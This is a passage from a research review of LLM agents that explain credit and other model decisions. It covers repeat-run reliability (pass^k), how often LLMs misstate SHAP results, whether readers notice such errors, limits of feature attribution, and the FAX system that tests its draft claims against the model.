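Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k to tell such agents apart. It is the chance that k repeated runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is:

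C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successful ones, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs from all n. A question the agent answers correctly in seven of eight runs scores 7/8 for k = 1, 21/28 or 0.75 for k = 2, and 0 for k = 8. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming, where a test can pick out a good solution, but an applicant has no such test for explanations.

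Pass^8 is 92% for the agent with eight fixed failures and 0.92⁸, or about 51%, for the agent with scattered failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that fixed failures are easier to manage because developers can find them and add safeguards. Any single round of testing can miss scattered failures.

However, if an applicant asks one of the eight questions the agent always gets wrong and then asks again to be sure, the repeated answer will look like confirmation. The bank can't tell which questions these are from the 92% average or the pass^8 of 92%, so it has to check the results question by question. It should worry most about failures on questions that many applicants ask, such as how to get approved.

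When an LLM's failures are scattered, asking again might produce a better answer, but the user has to recognize that it is better. ECHO is a 2025 tool-calling system for explanations, and its designers suggest that the LLM can try again until its answer is satisfactory. Nguyen and colleagues object that any plausible answer is likely to satisfy a user, whether or not it is correct.

Real agents show a mixture of the two patterns. In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on average, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The agent must therefore have completed some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

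### How consistent current models are

GPT-4o is now more than two years old. Newer models complete far more tasks, but they still give different results on repeated runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on business workflows in which each action changes the state of a simulated system. GPT-5.4 completed 91% of the workflows at least once in 20 attempts, but only 31% in all 20.

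The gap varies greatly with the kind of task. On short programming problems, the same study found that Claude Opus 5 averaged a 95.2% success rate and solved 94.5% of the problems in all five attempts. On the business workflows, the model averaged 66.5%. The study could not verify the settings behind its Claude results. Models can also rank differently by average than by consistency. On the programming problems, GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower average than GPT-5.4 but solved more problems in all five attempts.

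Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in τ-bench's airline domain and in GAIA, a collection of open-ended research tasks. Overall reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of model releases, and consistency of outcomes remained low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

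These differences appeared even though Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Temperature controls how much randomness an LLM uses in picking each token. At zero, the LLM always takes the most probable token, so identical inputs should produce identical answers. But servers process many requests together, and the grouping can change tiny rounding errors in the arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally probable, such an error can change which one the LLM writes, and everything after it may differ. A bank therefore can't make its agent repeatable just by setting the temperature to zero.

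Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured separately how consistently agents choose functions and the arguments for them. Six models each performed 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times at a temperature of 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequences of functions and 0.69 for the arguments. The wording of the final answer matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Requests for explanations can be vague, as when a refused applicant types only "Why?". In the study, argument consistency was 0.52 for vague requests, such as "Get me ready for the investor call", and 0.72 for clear ones.

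In Yagubyan's tasks, variation in arguments was not significantly associated with failure, because many of the differences were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a case-insensitive search. That may not be true of explanations, because what-if queries with 150,000 and 140,000 produce different scores, and for the applicant that difference may decide whether the result is an approval. Yagubyan also tested older models, with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 among the strongest.

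The harness affects how well a model calls functions. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested 14 models with function calls written in JSON, a structured data format, and in program code. GPT-5.6 Sol was 10.6 percentage points more accurate with code than with JSON, while three older OpenAI models were 19.7 to 26.9 points less accurate. A bank that replaces its LLM should therefore test the whole agent again, even if the new model scores higher on a public leaderboard.

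One possible safeguard is to have the LLM rate its confidence in each answer and pass doubtful cases to a member of staff. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall. On the open-ended tasks in GAIA, however, the models did not become noticeably better at identifying which answers were wrong, and some of the newest did worse. This ability generally improved on the customer service tasks, which is more encouraging for a system with a short list of functions.

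Most of these tests are harder than explaining a loan decision. The bank's agent usually needs one call to one of eleven functions, whereas a business workflow may need many calls in the right order. On a set of multi-step banking tasks listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the best model, Qwen3.8 Max, scored only 51.3%, but that score is weak evidence of how often it would select the right explanation function. The finding that average success overstates consistency is more likely to apply to the bank's agent than any particular percentage is.

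Most studies of explanation agents have used older or smaller models than the 2026 reliability tests did. SimXAI's LLM is based on Llama 3.1, from 2024. The 2024 version of XAgent used Llama 2, and KnowThyself, a 2025 agent that explains language models, used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. A current frontier model might well select functions more accurately than SimXAI did, but Nguyen and colleagues did not compare LLMs. They also report accuracy but not pass^k, so their results do not show whether the applicant would get the same explanation if she asked the same question again.

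## How often does an LLM misstate an explanation, and do readers notice?

SimXAI's answers preserved the explanation method's output in just over 90% of its designers' tests. A score like this doesn't show what went wrong in the remaining answers, or how badly they would mislead someone. An LLM can misstate the loan applicant's explanation in six main ways:

| Error | What the explanation method returned | What the LLM might write |
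|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or sign | Income: +0.06 | "Your income lowered your score by 0.06." |
| Wrong ranking | Credit history: −0.21; loan amount: −0.09 | "The size of the loan counted against you most." |
| Added reason | Contributions for three features | "You have also not been in your job for long." |
| Contribution told as a real-world cause | Credit history: −0.21 | "Your credit history means you will probably miss repayments." |
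| Unsupported advice | SHAP contributions only | "Pay off one credit card and you will be approved." |
| Lost condition or uncertainty | With everything else unchanged, a loan of 140,000 scores 0.53 | "Ask for 140,000 next year and you will get the loan." |

Software can catch the first two errors by comparing the answer with the output, and the third by comparing it with the model's list of features. The other three are harder to catch because the answer starts with a correct result and then claims more than that result supports.

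### How often LLMs get the direction wrong

Most measurements of these errors concern narratives, short texts in which an LLM retells SHAP results as a story. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five LLMs explain 400 unfavourable decisions, 100 from each of four datasets. The datasets cover loan applications from the 1970s (German Credit), employees, school students and law school applicants. For each decision, the LLM received the person's data, typical values among successful applicants, and the three features with the largest SHAP contributions.

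A separate LLM then extracted three things from each narrative: the value it gave for each feature, the direction in which the feature pushed the decision, and the feature's rank in importance. Software compared these with the SHAP input. The researchers checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct. For the German Credit refusals, the narratives were right this often:

| LLM | Feature value | Direction | Rank | Direction, all four datasets |
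|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% | 71.2% |

All five LLMs copied at least 90% of the applicants' data correctly, but the two small models at the bottom of the table got about a third of the directions wrong. Rank accuracy makes the rankings look worse than they are, because a single swap puts two features out of place.

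These percentages are per feature, but each applicant reads a narrative that covers several. At 92.7%, GPT-4.1 gave the wrong direction for about 22 of 300 features. Depending on how those errors were spread across the narratives, between 8 and 22 of the 100 refused applicants would have read at least one reason with the wrong direction.

In 86% of the direction errors across the four datasets, the LLM presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues use the term *plausible falsehoods* for statements that sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP output. In the German Credit data, having no checking account, no known savings and a "critical" credit history all favour the applicant, although they sound bad. GPT-4o mini never described these features correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

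Telling the invented applicant that her income was too low would be this kind of error, because her income raised her score. Across the datasets, the two small models presented 51% to 59% of such favourable features as reasons for the decision, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

For a third of the students, all three features in the SHAP input pushed towards passing, but the model still predicted failure. Two of the LLMs then told students who had never failed a class that they had faced "challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini also altered facts about employees. It told some who had received outside job offers that they had received few, and added that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role.

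GPT-4o mini also mentioned features that the predictive model never used. Although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used students' health, the LLM mentioned health in 28% of narratives for students in poorer health and in 2% of those for other students. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome.

Particular feature values trigger these errors, so some groups receive more of them. Having one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men were in this range, so GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature to only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Van den Bulck and colleagues found no significant group differences for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1.

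The study used one prompt and one run per case. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-4.1, and the results suggest they would make fewer direction errors. But the small models did worst, and a bank may choose one to keep applicants' data on its own servers.

### Why the errors sound reasonable

An older study, *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024), tested whether an LLM's general knowledge can override the numbers in its prompt. Four LLMs received SHAP tables with every sign reversed and the order of importance inverted. An LLM might have to explain, for example, why scoring goals had reduced a football team's chance of an award. In 15% to 31% of cases, depending on the model, the narrative gave the original direction instead of the one in the prompt. With unaltered tables, the same LLMs got at most about 4% of directions wrong.

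The reversal most often undone in the student data was for the number of classes a student had previously failed. It is hard to explain why failing more classes would help someone pass. Real SHAP tables also contain odd results, and these may be the ones an engineer most needs to see, because a strange contribution can reveal a fault in the predictive model, and an LLM that makes it sound plausible hides that fault.

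Accuracy also depended on the prompt. The LLMs got the directions right 96% to 99% of the time with a detailed prompt, but only 77% to 92% of the time with a minimal prompt and the same data. The research team wrote 60 narratives by hand and got about 97% of the directions right, roughly the same as the LLMs with the detailed prompt. These LLMs date from 2024, so the study is better evidence of the mechanism than of current error rates.

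Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also asked the LLMs to suggest why each feature might have mattered. A narrative might say that fouls hurt a team's chances because football does not reward aggressive play, a reason that SHAP does not supply. The scoring method treats such reasons as assumptions and leaves them out of the accuracy figures, so presenting a feature's contribution to the prediction as a real-world cause does not count as an error. Under this method, the loan applicant could be told "your credit history lowered your score because people like you struggle to repay" without the reason being scored as a mistake.

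The researchers tried to catch bad assumptions with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to an LLM. When they corrupted 47 assumptions by hand, perplexity rose for 42 of them. When the LLMs wrote their own assumptions from reversed tables, it did not rise consistently. The researchers suggest that the LLMs were making even false results sound as plausible as possible, which would defeat any check that relies on plausibility.

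Other early work on narratives contains less information about such errors. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues note that user surveys had focused on whether people preferred narratives and had not examined whether the narratives were faithful. *Explingo* (2024) uses one component, built on GPT-4o, to write the narrative and another to grade its quality automatically.

### Checking a narrative and polishing it

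Software that can detect a wrong direction or rank can also prompt the LLM to correct it. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) started with 100 narratives by DeepSeek-V3, each about four features, and found at least one error in 31 of them. This overstates the usual error rate because they generated the set four times and chose the worst one. Even in that set, only 3 of the 20 narratives about credit had an error.

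Most of the errors were in ranking, and they were more common in longer explanations. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, rank accuracy fell from about 90% with four features to 75% with eight, while direction accuracy stayed at about 96%. Newer models' first drafts were more accurate on direction. GPT-5 scored 98.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.3%, although each model extracted the information from its own drafts for scoring.

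He and Martens then sent each list of errors back to an LLM for revision. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 3 after two rounds. The starting number is 30 here because the checker read one narrative differently from before. With other versions of the system, some of the remaining errors were the checker's own mistakes. For example, a narrative might call one factor's effect "slight" and the next one's "minor", and LLMs disagreed about which word implied the larger effect.

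Adding an agent to improve the flow of the text undid most of the gain. After two rounds, 28 narratives were unfaithful with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47 with Mistral Medium 3.1. The agent had suggested changes such as grouping all the positive factors together, which reads better but no longer presents the factors in order of importance. An editor could damage the applicant's explanation in the same way by moving her income to the start to soften the refusal.

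This loop checks values, directions and ranks. It would not catch the advice about the credit card, a cause the LLM made up for a correct contribution, or a missing condition. All three studies deal with SHAP, so they provide no error rates for counterfactuals.

### How experts and laypeople rated the same answers

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) covered more explanation types and asked people to judge the answers. They took 20 excerpts from recorded conversations in which users had questioned a scripted dialogue system about a loan decision or a diabetes risk score. The excerpts were split evenly among SHAP, counterfactuals, similar cases and background knowledge (written arguments about the subject, such as why glucose matters for diabetes).

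For each excerpt, an OpenAI model wrote an alternative to the original template answer. The paper calls the model GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another. Its prompt contained the prediction, the explanation and any earlier conversation, and told it not to invent anything. Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople then rated both answers from 1 to 5. Their instructions were to treat any information missing from the supplied context as incorrect, however plausible it seemed. The average ratings were:

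| | Experts: template | Experts: LLM | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| – SHAP | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| – Counterfactuals | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| – Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
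| – Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |

Both groups found the LLM's answers significantly more coherent, plausible and useful, but the experts rated them significantly lower for factual correctness. Laypeople rated them slightly higher for correctness, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). The paper's abstract reports this difference as a finding, but it is safer to conclude only that laypeople, unlike the experts, did not rate the LLM's answers as less correct.

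The experts judged the SHAP answers worst, followed by the counterfactual answers. The SHAP errors came partly from how the software presented the data. The original system used a bar chart with its axis flipped so that positive bars pointed towards the good outcome, and the prompt described this chart in words. The LLM sometimes interpreted the bars in the more usual way and got the directions wrong. A plain table of signed contributions might have prevented this. In the counterfactual answers, the LLM sometimes added assumptions or dropped a condition. For example, it could tell the applicant about the loan of 140,000 without adding "if everything else stays the same".

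Background knowledge was the only area where the experts rated the LLM's answers about as correct as the templates. There, the LLM only had to rephrase a written argument.

The ratings of factual correctness need caution because the raters hardly agreed on them. Feustel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for laypeople, even though the calculation used only the three most consistent raters in each group. Experts agreed somewhat more about SHAP, at 0.30. Technical faults also hid some SHAP charts from participants, and only seven people rated all 20 excerpts.

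The experts' SHAP result is based on five LLM answers and 20 ratings of them, but a gap of 2.2 points on a five-point scale is still hard to dismiss. The study does not provide an error rate, because it averaged people's opinions instead of counting mistakes against an answer key.

### What readers can detect

The raters had an easier task than the loan applicant, who sees only the answer. The raters knew to look for inaccuracies and could compare each answer with the explanation method's output, apart from the missing charts.

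She can still catch some errors from what she knows about herself. If the answer wrongly states that she asked for 280,000 or has just changed jobs, she will probably notice. Similarly, an employee with several outside job offers would notice being told that he had few. But she can't tell whether income raised her score, or whether credit history mattered more than loan amount. In the narrative studies, LLMs got people's data right more often than the direction or rank of each feature, so she is less able to check the more common errors.

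The two kinds of detection experiment are easy to confuse. Some test whether readers notice that an explanation is wrong, while others test whether an explanation helps readers notice that the AI's decision is wrong.

*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment in which Lakkaraju and Bastani built a predictive model that made bail decisions using race and gender, which it should not have used. Participants who saw a misleading explanation were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model than those who saw no explanation, although its decisions were the same. This is the closest test of the applicant's situation, because the explanation concerned a separate predictive model. The experiment had only 41 participants, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. It measured trust in the model, not whether people could point to the error,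 and it did not involve an LLM misstating a correct output.

Experiments on whether explanations help people spot wrong decisions have produced mixed results. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that people could tell to some extent when an AI prediction was wrong, but that adding an explanation did not significantly change this. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists three such experiments. Detection was high in one, about 50% in another and lower in the third. These studies predate LLM agents, and their explanations were not deliberately false, but they suggest that readers don't reliably use an explanation to question a decision, even when it gives them a chance to.

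*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) tested explanations of a language model's own answers with 136 people. Participants rated explanations of wrong answers as less helpful and lower in quality than explanations of correct ones, but their overall trust in the AI and satisfaction with the explanations did not differ. Readers may sense a problem with one answer without becoming more careful about the system. This evidence applies only indirectly to the loan applicant, because participants could judge the answer as well as the explanation, while she cannot check whether the bank's score was right.

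Readers also have to read an explanation to find an error in it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study of decision support, found that participants did not read every AI explanation in detail, contrary to what the researchers had assumed. Someone whose loan depends on the answer may read more carefully than a study participant, although she might also stop reading once she sees that the loan was refused.

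None of these experiments showed people an LLM's misstatement of a correct SHAP or counterfactual result and counted how many noticed. Van den Bulck and colleagues measured such misstatements but had no human readers, and left the effect on applicants to future work. We therefore don't know how often an applicant would detect a plausible falsehood. The rate may well be low, because such falsehoods match what people already believe about refusals.

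### Correct templates can mislead too

Defenders of LLM agents can reply that an accurate template is of little use if the reader misunderstands it, and the annotation study offers some support. Experts rated the template answers 4.54 for factual correctness, while laypeople rated the same answers 3.59. For counterfactuals, the scores were 4.49 and 3.17. If the experts were right, many laypeople failed to recognize a correct answer as correct. Laypeople also rated the templates' usefulness at only 2.49. Feustel and colleagues acknowledge that some templates were technical and poorly worded, so better writing might have narrowed the gap. The study did not test comprehension, so it cannot show how many people misunderstood the templates.

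Templates can also contain reasons that have nothing to do with the predictive model. *Towards a Deeper Understanding* (Feustel, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) describes a scripted dialogue that offered prewritten arguments about lending and diabetes alongside SHAP and other explanations. When a user asked how the duration of a loan affected the chance of acceptance, the dialogue replied that lenders might look more favourably on larger loans for home improvements or business expansion. The reply sounds reasonable, but it doesn't address duration, and it describes lenders in general rather than the model that made the decision.

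The researchers tested the dialogue with 80 people, some of whom received predictions from a deliberately faulty model. It was trained on data with every label reversed, so it tended to approve bad risks and refuse good ones. In the loan task, users who requested the arguments agreed with the faulty model more than those who did not, with average ratings of 4.15 and 3.30 out of 5 (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple comparisons). The researchers had expected the arguments to help users recognise that the model was faulty.

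This result comes from only 13 conversations with the arguments and 27 without them. Users also chose whether to request the arguments, so those who did may already have been more trusting. In the diabetes task, the ratings for the faulty model were almost identical, at 3.12 and 3.13. The loan result therefore suggests that templates can mislead, but it doesn't show how often they do. The researchers had reviewed and edited the arguments by hand before the study, but each one described what usually matters to lenders, and the faulty model had learned the opposite.

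## Can an explanation repeat its source correctly and still misdescribe the model?

Yes, it can. An explanation method summarizes a predictive model, and a correctly calculated summary can still give a false impression of how the model behaves. Users get the same false impression whether a template prints the summary or an LLM agent rewords it accurately. Comparing the answer with the method's output will not reveal the problem, because the two agree.

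### How a correct SHAP value can mislead

Suppose the bank's model gives 0.38 to everyone with the loan applicant's income who asks for 180,000, whatever their credit history. Her SHAP contribution for credit history is still −0.21, the largest of the three, so she could reasonably but wrongly conclude that a better credit history would have raised her score.

SHAP can still return −0.21, because it averages over the six orders in which the three features could become known. The expected score might change as follows when credit history becomes known:

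| Features already known | Number of orders | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.62 | 0.32 | −0.30 |
| Loan amount | 1 | 0.59 | 0.24 | −0.35 |
| Income | 1 | 0.72 | 0.41 | −0.31 |
| Loan amount and income | 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |

The average over the six orders is:

(2 × −0.30 − 0.35 − 0.31 + 2 × 0) / 6 = −0.21

Only the last row matches the applicant's situation, because the bank knows both her loan amount and her income. The other rows reflect how much credit history matters for applicants in general. The −0.21 is correct as an average, but she can't use it to work out what would happen if she repaired her credit history and applied for the same loan.

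The sign of a contribution is also easy to misread, because SHAP compares a person's value with typical values rather than with a slightly higher one. If a model's score rises steadily with income, someone with a below-average income gets a negative contribution for income, even though earning more would raise the score. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) tested whether crowd workers could use explanations to predict the effect of such changes. Those who saw SHAP values generally did no better than guessing, while some who saw LIME explanations were highly accurate.

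A feature can even move the score a long way without affecting the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give an example with three features that each equal 1:

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

The score is 22, and the system makes a positive decision whenever the score is at least 1. SHAP gives A₁ and A₂ contributions of 6 each and A₃ the largest, 10. But setting A₃ to 0 lowers the score to 2, so the decision stays positive. Calculating SHAP values for the decision instead of the score fixes this fault, since A₃ then gets 0 and the other two get 0.5 each. However, a second system that multiplies A₁ by A₂ has the same SHAP values. In that system, changing either A₁ or A₂ reverses the decision, while in the first system both have to change.

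### How far the problem extends

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that such failures are not limited to a few unusual models. Their theorem covers methods that, like SHAP, are both complete and linear. A *complete* method's contributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score, as local accuracy requires. When a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, a *linear* method bases each feature's contribution on that feature's effect alone.

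For any contribution and any pattern of behaviour near the case, Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct a model that has both. One model with a contribution of −0.21 for credit history might raise the applicant's score when her history improves, another might lower it, and a third might ignore the change. Someone who sees only the contribution therefore can't distinguish them. In the paper's terms, any test that relies on the contribution alone satisfies:

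specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the test must distinguish models that ignore the change from models that respond to it. Its specificity is the chance that it correctly identifies a model that ignores the change, and its sensitivity is the chance that it correctly identifies one that responds, each measured on the model of that kind that is hardest to identify. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, so the contribution guarantees no better result than guessing.

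This worst-case result applies to flexible models, such as neural networks of moderate size, but not to linear models. It leaves open whether models trained on real data behave this way. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets, raised and lowered individual features, and checked whether SHAP had indicated the better direction. Its performance was close to random guessing. LIME and gradient-based methods could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

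*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) found similar evidence in credit data. It tested whether changing only one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest could reverse a prediction. On German Credit, each feature alone could do so in at most half of cases, and often in fewer than 30%. But on another dataset, which included a loan grade closely tied to repayment, changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough.

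Researchers have also built classifiers in which SHAP's ranking is wrong by a logical standard. They call a feature irrelevant if its value belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value, the quantity SHAP calculates or approximates. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the result and constructs classifiers in which a relevant feature scores zero. These examples prove the failure is possible, but they don't measure how often a bank would encounter it.

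Some explanations misdescribe the model because of choices that users never see. When features are correlated, for example, engineers have to decide how SHAP should fill in the features it treats as unknown. The *interventional* version ignores the correlation, while the *observational* version uses values that normally accompany the known features. If people with poor credit histories tend to request large loans, the observational version can attribute some of the effect of credit history to the loan amount. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) found that interventional SHAP values were better for working out how to change a model's prediction, while observational ones were better for finding the true causes in biological data when the model used few features.

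LIME and approximate decision trees have a further weakness, because they explain a *surrogate*, a simpler model fitted to imitate the original. A surrogate tree might agree with the bank's model on 95% of applications, but for the other 5%, its decision path would explain a decision that the bank did not make. Even when both models output a refusal, the tree's may be based on the applicant's credit history when the bank's model used the loan amount.

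*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods of calculating explanations on four datasets and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had met this problem in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve it. A menu dialogue shows whichever method its designers installed, and so does an LLM agent like SimXAI, whose LLM cannot choose between SHAP and LIME.

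### Running the model instead

Editing the applicant's credit history and running the predictive model again tests, without approximation, whether that history decided her case. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that this makes a computer's decisions easier to explain than natural events, because anyone who controls the inputs can observe what would have happened if they had been different. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend querying the model directly many times when no attribution method is reliable for the question.

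A script can run such tests too. TalkToModel perturbs the highest-ranked features to choose between SHAP and LIME, although this only identifies the better of the available rankings. A what-if button also gives a result directly from the model.

However, each test covers only the change that the engineer makes. The spotless credit history had no effect on a request for 180,000, but it might matter for a request for 150,000. Testing one feature at a time can also miss features that work together. In the first system from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, changing A₁ alone or A₂ alone leaves the decision unchanged, so testing each separately would suggest that neither matters. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features that reverses the decision when all of them change, where no smaller part of the set can do the same. This definition allows for features that work together,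 but finding such sets takes more runs, since eleven features already make 55 pairs.

The edited case also has to make sense. The model will score an application with no income and a loan of 180,000, but the score is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

### How FAX tests a draft

Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), the system that Kim and colleagues built, makes an LLM agent run these tests before it answers. The agent plans, calls explanation methods and writes a draft, much as other agents do. FAX then treats the draft as a set of hypotheses about the predictive model and checks them in four steps:

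1. The LLM splits the draft into claims specific enough to test.
2. It sorts the evidence for each claim. Results that come directly from running the model count as reliable. Claims that rest only on SHAP or on the LLM's general knowledge need testing, as do claims that conflict with the facts of the case.
3. It plans up to three tests per claim and states what the model should do if the claim is true. The best tests are those that could prove it wrong.
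4. It runs the tests and marks each claim as *refuted*, *corroborated* or *inconclusive*.

In this stage, the LLM can use only two tools. One edits the input and returns the model's decision. The other supplies counterfactuals, which it accepts only if the model's decision really changes. Applied to the loan refusal, the checks might go like this:

| Claim in the draft | Existing evidence | Test | Result | Status |
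|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your credit history decided the case." | SHAP | Enter a spotless credit history | Score stays at 0.38 | Refuted |
| "A smaller loan would have helped." | SHAP | Lower the loan to 140,000 | Score rises to 0.53 | Corroborated |
| "More time in your job would have helped." | LLM's general knowledge | Enter a longer time in the job | Edit fails, because the model has no such feature | Inconclusive |

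The LLM then rewrites the answer. It can keep corroborated claims, but it removes or corrects refuted ones and either omits inconclusive ones or marks them as uncertain. The applicant might read that a loan of 140,000 would have scored 0.53 with everything else unchanged, and that a spotless credit history would not have raised her score for the loan she requested.

On the third claim, FAX could still tell her that more time in her job "may" have helped, although a simple check against the model's list of features would rule it out. The LLM can also make mistakes when it decides what counts as a claim, designs the tests or interprets the results. It writes the final answer after the tests have finished, so any new claim it adds then goes unchecked.

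### How the faithfulness score works

To measure whether this helps, Kim and colleagues used *simulatability*, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict the model's behaviour in new cases. Their evaluator, another LLM, reads an explanation and writes five hypotheses, each with a claim, an edit to the case and the decision that should follow. Software runs the predictive model on each edited case, and the faithfulness score is the share of predicted decisions that match the model's.

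An evaluator that read "Your credit history decided the case" might predict that the model would approve the application if the credit history were spotless. The model would return 0.38, which is still a refusal, so the prediction would be wrong. This is a better test than asking an LLM to rate the explanation, because the evaluator never judges whether the explanation sounds right.

Kim and colleagues applied the score to Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They trained three models to play it with different goals: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. General knowledge of the game is a poor guide to these models, because two of them may do the same thing for different reasons. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a model, a game state and a question such as "Why does the model collect wood?" The averages were:

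| System | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of explanation methods | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| LLM without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Agent that calls tools freely | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| FAX's workflow without verification | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same workflow with reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The unverified agents wrote almost flawless prose, but their explanations were hardly more useful for predicting the model's behavior than those of an LLM with no access to the model. The gap between FAX and the unverified agents was widest for "why" questions, where FAX scored 0.54 and the agents scored 0.08 and 0.13.

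In the reflection test, the most informative comparison, Kim and colleagues had the LLM reconsider 123 drafts, three for each scenario, without running any tests. The revised answers scored 0.18, the same as the original drafts. FAX's answers, which came from the same drafts, scored 0.40 in this round, and FAX did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. Since reconsidering the drafts did not raise the score, the gain of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28) came from testing the claims.

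FAX's answers scored 0.46 in the main evaluation and 0.40 in this one. The scores differ because the evaluator wrote new hypotheses each time. With a smaller LLM as evaluator, the score was 0.28, although FAX still came first. These scores don't measure the share of true statements in an explanation, because a true but vague statement can lead to a wrong prediction, and the evaluator may misjudge what a statement implies. The tests also differ between explanations, and they may be easier for an explanation that describes a few simple behaviours.

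FAX may have an advantage here because it checks its claims with the same kind of edits that the evaluator uses to score them. If an answer reports what happened after an edit, the evaluator can propose that edit again. The tests on tabular data gave such copied edits less weight, but the game score counts all five hypotheses equally.

### Why an LLM without tools did best on familiar data

The tabular tests used TalkToModel's three datasets and predictive models, with 12 questions for each dataset. A prediction counted as correct if the edit moved the model's score in the expected direction, so random explanations would score about 0.5. After testing the original models, Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models without it. The average scores were:

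| System | Original models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| LLM without tools | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Agent that calls tools freely | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| FAX's workflow without verification | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| FAX | 0.70 | 0.71 |

On the original models, verification made no difference, and the LLM that never queried the model outperformed every system that did. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the familiarity of the datasets. An LLM's training text probably linked high glucose to diabetes and prior crimes to reoffending. A model trained on these datasets usually learns the same patterns, so a generic explanation predicts its behaviour well. Similarly, an LLM could correctly tell the loan applicant that a smaller loan would help, without any information about the bank's model.

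The researchers retrained the models without a feature that general knowledge favours, so that explanations based on that knowledge rather than on the model should fail. The score of the LLM without tools fell from 0.78 to 0.44 on COMPAS when they removed the number of prior crimes, and from 0.74 to 0.66 on German Credit when they removed the loan amount. But on the diabetes data it rose from 0.71 to 0.79 when they removed glucose, which reliance on general knowledge does not explain.

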